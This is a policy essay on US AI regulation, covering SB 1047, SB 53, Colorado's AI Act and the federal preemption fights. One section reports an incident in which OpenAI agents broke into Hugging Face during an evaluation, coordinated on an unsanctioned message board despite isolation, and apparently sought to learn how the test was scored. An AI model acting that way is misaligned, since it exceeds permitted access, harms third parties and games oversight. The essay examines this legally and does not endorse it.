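R Street's objection would have applied to any version of the bill. In *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter R Street signed with seven other groups, it objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". The day after the veto, R Street repeated the principle, which Thierer shares, that the law should regulate what AI systems do rather than how powerful they are. It counted 439 federal departments, as well as independent agencies, that could already act on AI in their own fields, and its main examples were the aviation, drug and road-safety regulators. It added that injured people could go to court over harms the agencies did not address.

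Rules on uses work well when an identifiable business uses a model for an identifiable purpose. A hospital that relies on a bad diagnostic tool has a regulator, a licence to lose and patients who can sue. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the bill closely, argued that this approach fails for catastrophes. A general-purpose model can do any job its users give it, he wrote, and a terrorist with a downloaded copy will ignore rules about permitted uses. Once the weights are public nobody can recall them, so the developer is the last party who can prevent the harm. He also expected rules on uses to burden ordinary businesses far more than SB 1047 would, because they would add forms and restrictions for every application, while the bill applied only to a few very large developers.

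### Newsom's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gave two main reasons. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The second reason is close to R Street's, but the first, taken at face value, is an argument for wider regulation.

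Newsom rejected most of the rest of the libertarian case. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. R Street left this out of its account of the veto and said Newsom rejected the bill because of the "potential expense" to innovation, a phrase from the end of his sentence about dangerous smaller models.

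Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's explanation for the veto. Mowshowitz attributed it to lobbying, ambition or fear for the industry. He doubted that Newsom would have signed a stricter bill, especially since Newsom had warned a few weeks earlier that SB 1047 might have a chilling effect. Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. There is little reason to credit the think tanks with the veto, since Newsom mentioned none of them in his veto message and the opposition also included OpenAI, Meta, most of the venture capital industry, Nancy Pelosi and eight of California's members of Congress.

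### SB 53 and its successors

Newsom had promised to keep working on the problem, and he asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025, their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. An early version passed the state Senate 37–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill that September.

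SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the mandatory audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes it as choosing disclosure over restrictions on capability, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says it fills a gap left by Congress. Newsom therefore did not oppose regulating models in principle, or even using a threshold based on size, as long as the duties were light enough.

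After the veto, R Street hoped other states would not copy California's model-level approach and expected the debate to move to Washington. But New York copied the approach in the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiations brought it close to SB 53. The federal FRONTIER Act followed in July 2026, a month after Thierer and Chilson asked Congress for a statute on frontier model safety. Their request makes it hard for them to oppose such a law in principle, though they can still object to its terms.

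### How Ball changed his mind

In mid-2024 Ball still objected in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* to "all regulation of AI models rather than people's conduct with AI". He helped draft a federal bill to override laws like SB 1047. Under the standard in *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, courts would presume that a person who misused a model was responsible for the harm unless that person could show that the model itself had failed.

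Ball (2024) thought Newsom was wise to veto SB 1047, but warned in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that politicians might now try to regulate how AI is used, with an impact assessment for every business that wanted to try something new. California's contractors already had to document all their uses of generative AI. He suggested considering SB 1047's ideas on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency one at a time, and wrote that nobody should assume AI will go well by default. Two weeks later he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was far more worried about catastrophe, published a proposal for transparency at the leading AI companies.

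In 2025 Ball joined the Trump White House, where he helped write its AI Action Plan, and then moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. That August he praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint. He still did not support SB 1047, but he had come to accept placing duties on developers because they build frontier models, which R Street's principle rules out.

Ball and Thierer still agree on much else. Like Ball, R Street objects to compulsory impact assessments, and it criticised Colorado's AI law for requiring them. When R Street recommends regulating uses of AI, it mostly means enforcing existing law after a particular use has proved harmful, which Ball does not object to. Ball and Thierer differ over the few companies at the frontier. Ball thinks the public needs to know what those companies are building before anything goes wrong. Thierer and Chilson moved towards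 a frontier statute only in June 2026, mainly because the government had treated Anthropic arbitrarily.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

R Street said SB 1047 rested on "hypothetical harms", and the August letter called them "entirely theoretical". The letter cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The following month, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. METR also found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

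Nobody died, and there is no sign of damage near $500 million, so the catastrophes SB 1047 listed are still hypothetical, but the way they could happen is now less hypothetical. The August letter called for laws that hold "bad actors" responsible for misusing AI. In this case, the agents broke into another company's systems while their developer, OpenAI, was testing them, and no outsider had misused anything. A rule about how AI is used would hardly have applied, since OpenAI had not put the agents to work for any customer.

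R Street can fairly point to the courts, since California did not need SB 1047 to sue OpenAI on November 16. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It sued four months after the attack, a tolerable delay for a break-in of this size, and whether the suit will succeed is unknown.

SB 1047 would probably have applied, though less forcefully than its supporters might hope. A current OpenAI frontier model would almost certainly exceed both thresholds. The ban on using a model that poses an unreasonable risk would not have stopped the test, because it exempted "reasonable evaluation". A prosecutor could argue, however, that an evaluation that lets hundreds of agents attack another company is not reasonable. The duties that began before training had no such exemption. OpenAI would have had to maintain a working way to shut down its models, publish a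 protocol, and take reasonable care to keep its models from posing unreasonable risks of catastrophe. An outside auditor would have been checking its compliance with these duties since January 2026.

The company would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, which the bill defined as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through, among other things, a model's unrequested behaviour or a critical failure of controls. Both happened, so the question would have been whether they raised the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53, which was in force at the time, is narrower. It counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt or killed. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

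## State AI laws and the attempt to override them

In May 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act. It regulates more ordinary software, such as programs that help decide who gets a job or an apartment. Thierer and his colleagues have since cited the act as a reason for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

### Colorado's law

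The act covered AI systems that help make "consequential" decisions in fields such as housing, employment, health care and education. Developers and the businesses using the systems, called deployers, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias. The act also required detailed documentation and impact assessments. For example, if a landlord screened tenants with scoring software, someone had to check it for bias even if no tenant had complained.

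*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that this was a real change. Courts usually impose liability for discrimination only after it has happened, and mostly on the landlord or employer, because a software supplier is harder to sue.

In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), a filing to a House working group, Thierer argued for R Street that such laws copy Europe, overload entrepreneurs with paperwork and wrongly assume that AI is inherently biased. He also objected that states define terms such as "high-risk" and "reasonable care" differently, so small firms must wait for officials to interpret them. The objection to "reasonable care" is weak, because the common-law remedies that Thierer himself recommends often rely on the same standard. His objection to "high-risk" is stronger, because the category is newer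 and courts have had little chance to clarify it.

Some AI systems are biased and their victims seldom find out, which was reason enough for the law even if AI isn't inherently biased. A rejected tenant rarely knows how the software scored her, let alone how it scored other applicants, and without that information she will struggle to bring the after-the-fact lawsuit that Thierer prefers.

When he signed the act, Polis warned that a patchwork of state laws could create "a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress for a national approach. In August 2025 he called a special session to amend the act, but legislators could agree only to postpone it until June 30, 2026.

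On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Two weeks later, the US Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, according to a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom. Three days after that, Jung writes, the court blocked enforcement completely. Because the state had already agreed to a pause, the order is poor evidence of how judges would rule on the law's constitutionality.

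Legislators then advanced a narrower replacement, SB 189, which Jung expected Polis to sign. According to slides from the law firm FKKS (2026), the revision divides liability between developers and deployers under existing discrimination law, depending on the system's intended use. That is much closer to what Thierer wanted. Either side of the preemption debate can cite Colorado's retreat. The state reconsidered a law its own governor disliked, but only after two years and a lawsuit backed by the federal government.

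### Fifty rulebooks or one

The patchwork argument begins with the fact that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a state that regulates the model affects customers in the other 49. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), Thierer told a House subcommittee in September that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce to prevent such spillovers. He added that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier models.

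Complying with the law also has fixed costs. If, hypothetically, each state's rules cost every firm $200,000 a year in lawyers and audits, complying in ten states would cost $2 million a year. That is a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but negligible for Google. This concern applies more to laws like Colorado's, which cover many businesses, than to SB 53, whose main duties fall on large developers.

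Costs add up like this only if a company can't comply with every state's law by following the strictest one. Thierer tends to assume that it can, since he warns that firms everywhere will have to meet "the most aggressive regulatory baseline" and that California and New York will dictate national policy. Huddleston has argued the opposite about privacy laws, writing that states follow different models, so a business may have to pay to comply with each. Satya Marar of Mercatus quotes this passage in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026).

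Thierer warns that one state's legislature will in effect set the rule for the whole country, while Huddleston warns that companies will face many different rules. Either can happen. If one state requires an audit every year and another every two years, a company can satisfy both with a yearly audit. But no single policy can comply with both states' laws when one requires a chatbot to check users' ages and the other forbids collecting the data needed for the check.

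Congress has dealt with both problems before. Fu and Phillips-Robins recall that in the 1960s carmakers dropped their opposition to national emissions standards once several states threatened to follow California. Experts thought Vermont's rule on labelling genetically modified food was misguided, and many other states were considering similar ones. Vermont's rule lasted less than a month before a weaker federal rule replaced it. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins found no AI law about to spread this way. Virginia's governor had vetoed a bill resembling Colorado's, and Texas had cut its own version down before passing it.

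The patchwork has become more real since then, mainly because of chatbots that act as companions. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 14 states that enacted companion chatbot laws or similar laws this year. Republicans fully control the government in eight of them and Democrats in six. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, describes how the measures differ. Washington's law makes companion chatbots identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm. A Michigan bill would require age checks, and Georgia's SB 540 also covers chatbots embedded in other products. A small company that adds a chatbot to its app could plausibly struggle to comply with such varied rules.

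### Counting bills and costs

Thierer usually measures the problem by counting bills. State and federal legislators introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024, and the total soon passed 1,000. But most bills die. In April 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, responded to the White House's complaints about state laws in *Patchwork or Consensus?* It cites a count by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, in which only 136 of 1,136 AI bills (12%) became law in 2025. Only 26 of the new laws, about 2% of the bills introduced, directly regulated AI companies.

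Many of the rest restrict people who misuse AI or impose no restrictions. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that many of the 107 AI laws states passed in 2024 banned sexual deepfakes, required labels on political advertising or set up study groups. A count of bills therefore mostly measures legislators' interest. Still, 26 laws in one year is a lot for a company that has to obey all of them. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that state legislators were considering more than 1,500 bills in 2026.

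Good figures on cost are harder to find. Thierer told the subcommittee that state rules could cost even more than Europe's, and he cites two essays by Will Rinehart on the cost of AI legislation in a footnote, but he repeats none of Rinehart's estimates. Marar gives figures for privacy laws. He writes that California's Consumer Privacy Act alone imposed an estimated $55 billion in compliance costs, and that 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

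The $55 billion is a forecast of the initial cost of complying, which economists prepared for California's attorney general in 2019, before the law took effect. The number of businesses affected was so uncertain that Marar gives it as between 15,643 and 570,066. His other figure seems to mix up two findings. The best-known study of apps and the GDPR, a 2022 paper by the economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues, found that about a third of *existing* apps left Google's store and that the entry of new ones fell by half, which is a worse result for the GDPR than the one Marar reports.

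Neither figure measures the cost of a patchwork of state laws. The $55 billion is the cost of one state's law, and most of it would remain if the other 49 states adopted the same law. The GDPR is a single regulation that replaced differing national laws across Europe. If it drove away a third of the apps, then strict rules can do damage even when they are uniform, and a strict federal AI law could do the same. These writers haven't estimated the extra cost of complying with differing rules, which they would need to do to support preemption.

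### The learning period and H.R. 1

Thierer proposed his learning-period moratorium in May 2024, and Lichfield (2025) quotes its terms in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*. The moratorium would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and "open-ended algorithmic liability", and would preempt state and local rules that interfere with a national market. It would bind the federal government as well as the states, and existing law would still apply. Thierer hoped it would give small developers room to grow and let officials find out which problems needed new rules.

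Thierer cites two precedents, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and a 2004 law that restrained federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Both were meant to be temporary, but Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight law now runs until 2028. The spaceflight law is also narrower than what Thierer proposes for AI. It limits rules meant to protect the people on board, who have accepted the risk, but companies still need a federal licence to launch because a falling rocket can hurt people who have not. Thierer would rule out new licences for AI even where outsiders bear the risk.

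In May 2025 House Republicans put a 10-year moratorium into H.R. 1, the budget bill they called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium was broader than Thierer's because it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI, including laws already in force and laws about how people use AI, but narrower because it left Congress and federal agencies free to regulate.

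Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators can strike out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Supporters connected the moratorium to spending by tying it to new federal broadband money. Senators also renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and added exceptions (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025). On June 30 Thierer published an article presenting a compromise between Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz as a path forward. The next day the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

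### Limited government and federal power

Thierer argues that keeping trade open between the states is one of the few jobs the Constitution plainly gives Congress. He is answering the objection that it seems odd for people who distrust Washington to ask it to overrule 50 elected legislatures. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), he and Kevin Frazier, then at the University of Texas, point to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating fares and routes. A libertarian can consistently support a federal law of that kind if it leaves people with fewer rules overall. But Congress could use the same power to impose a heavy rule on the whole country, and no state could then offer an escape from it.

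The airline law was also much narrower than the moratorium. Bullock notes that it preempted state rules on "rates, routes, or services" and left alone state laws on airport zoning, liability for damaged luggage and much else. He argues that if Congress had applied H.R. 1's approach to electricity a few years after its invention, states could have enforced general laws against fraud or negligence but could not have licensed electricians, because a licensing law would single out electricity. Nobody could have known that early, he argues, which rules belonged to which level of government.

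The other complaint is that the moratorium would have removed state regulation and, in Bullock's words, "replaced it with nothing". *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer on the New York State Senate's website, similarly argues that Congress is unlikely to pass a strong AI law, so the real choice is between state laws and almost no law.

Frazier and Thierer answer that consumer protection, civil rights and product defect law would all still apply to AI. They add that when Congress preempted state internet rules in the 1990s, it didn't replace them with a new regime. States could also write new laws as long as they didn't single out AI. Lichfield quotes Chilson as saying that if the moratorium threatened a law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI, a state could "just change the law" to require all similar systems, AI or not,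 to disclose their key characteristics.

That would probably work, but it would turn a rule about chatbots into a rule about many other kinds of software, which is a strange result for opponents of regulation. Frazier and Thierer's own example, in which a state worried about biased lending strengthens its discrimination law for all automated decision systems, is less certain to work. H.R. 1 listed automated decision systems among the things states could not regulate, so the new law might survive only if a court decided that it treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike.

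Lichfield accepts a narrow moratorium on rules for developers, but he would let states regulate uses of AI as they please. He argues that 50 simultaneous experiments are hard to improve on as a way to learn. Thierer replies that states stop being laboratories when one state's experiment binds everyone else. He is right about rules on how developers build models, but mostly wrong about a rule on how Illinois employers hire, which has little effect on employers in Ohio.

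By September 2025, Thierer was making a similar distinction. He asked Congress to preempt state laws on frontier models and mandatory bias audits, but to leave states free to punish harmful uses under general laws. He also acknowledged that Congress might consider light federal rules on transparency or liability.

### From executive order to federal bill

Republicans tried to add preemption to a defence bill in November 2025 and failed again. In December President Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. Jung found in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The threat alone may have worked in some places. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum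 in 2026* (2026) reports that it influenced Virginia legislators to hold back. But an executive order can't preempt state law by itself, and the next president can cancel it.

On January 28, 2026, Thierer and Chilson joined 41 other signatories in asking Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a national framework. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) does not specify which laws or for how long. Nobody from Cato or Mercatus signed. The signatories included industry associations and about a dozen state think tanks, such as Arizona's Goldwater Institute. These think tanks were in effect asking Congress to restrain their own states' legislatures.

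The White House published a four-page legislative framework in March. Critics called it empty, but Chilson (2026) argued in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* that they had misread it. He compared it to a "term sheet", the outline of demands that each side brings to a business deal. Six of its seven sections cover subjects other than preemption, including child safety, fraud and copyright, and each corresponds to a fight already under way in Congress. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws, their control over where data centres go and their authority over their own use of AI.

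Chilson also rejected the charge that preemption would give AI companies immunity. He wrote that ordinary injury lawsuits would continue and that companies would escape only new state duties that make developers pay for harm done by somebody else. This is a fair description of the framework, but SB 1047's supporters and opponents were arguing about precisely when a developer shares the blame for somebody else's misuse. The framework is also a term sheet, a starting point for negotiation, and an analysis on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists what Democrats found missing, including labour, privacy, transparency and a serious role for the states.

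On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years but would not affect laws on how models are used. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

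| | Thierer's moratorium, 2024 | H.R. 1, House version, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A fixed period | 10 years | 3 years |
| Whom it restrains | Federal, state and local governments | States and localities | States and localities |
| What it blocks | New AI regulators, licensing, open-ended liability and state rules that divide the market | Nearly all laws aimed specifically at AI | Laws on developing models |
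| New federal duties | Blocks most of them | None | Safety frameworks from large developers |

Thierer had wanted a pause on AI regulation at every level. The draft would instead move regulation of frontier models from the states to the federal government, and Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also leave much of Colorado's approach in place. A state could still regulate a landlord's use of tenant-screening software, though R Street had cited such laws as a main reason for preemption.

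Five days later, Huddleston called the draft an important moment "regardless of its specifics", because it meant Congress had recognised that neither a state patchwork nor a series of impermanent executive orders was the right approach. She wrote that if the country is to have an AI framework, the Constitution makes it Congress's job to create it. Safety groups objected to the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

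### After the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan a wave of legislation on AI and data centres from January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The morning after the election, he thought the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. That would still be fewer than the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and well below the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

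In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts deadlock, with Democrats preferring investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House. He expects states to pass more laws in the absence of federal action, first on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and then on robots. He fears most for small application companies and open-source AI.

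Londoño is more hopeful, because he thinks the threat of a veto gives Democrats a reason to write a bill that regulates lightly. But in October, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he had insisted that a federal framework must also preempt state law. Some Democrats refuse that trade, including Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House commission on AI and has denounced "any and all efforts to" preempt the states. With Democrats in control of Congress, Londoño's bargain depends on how many of them would accept preemption.
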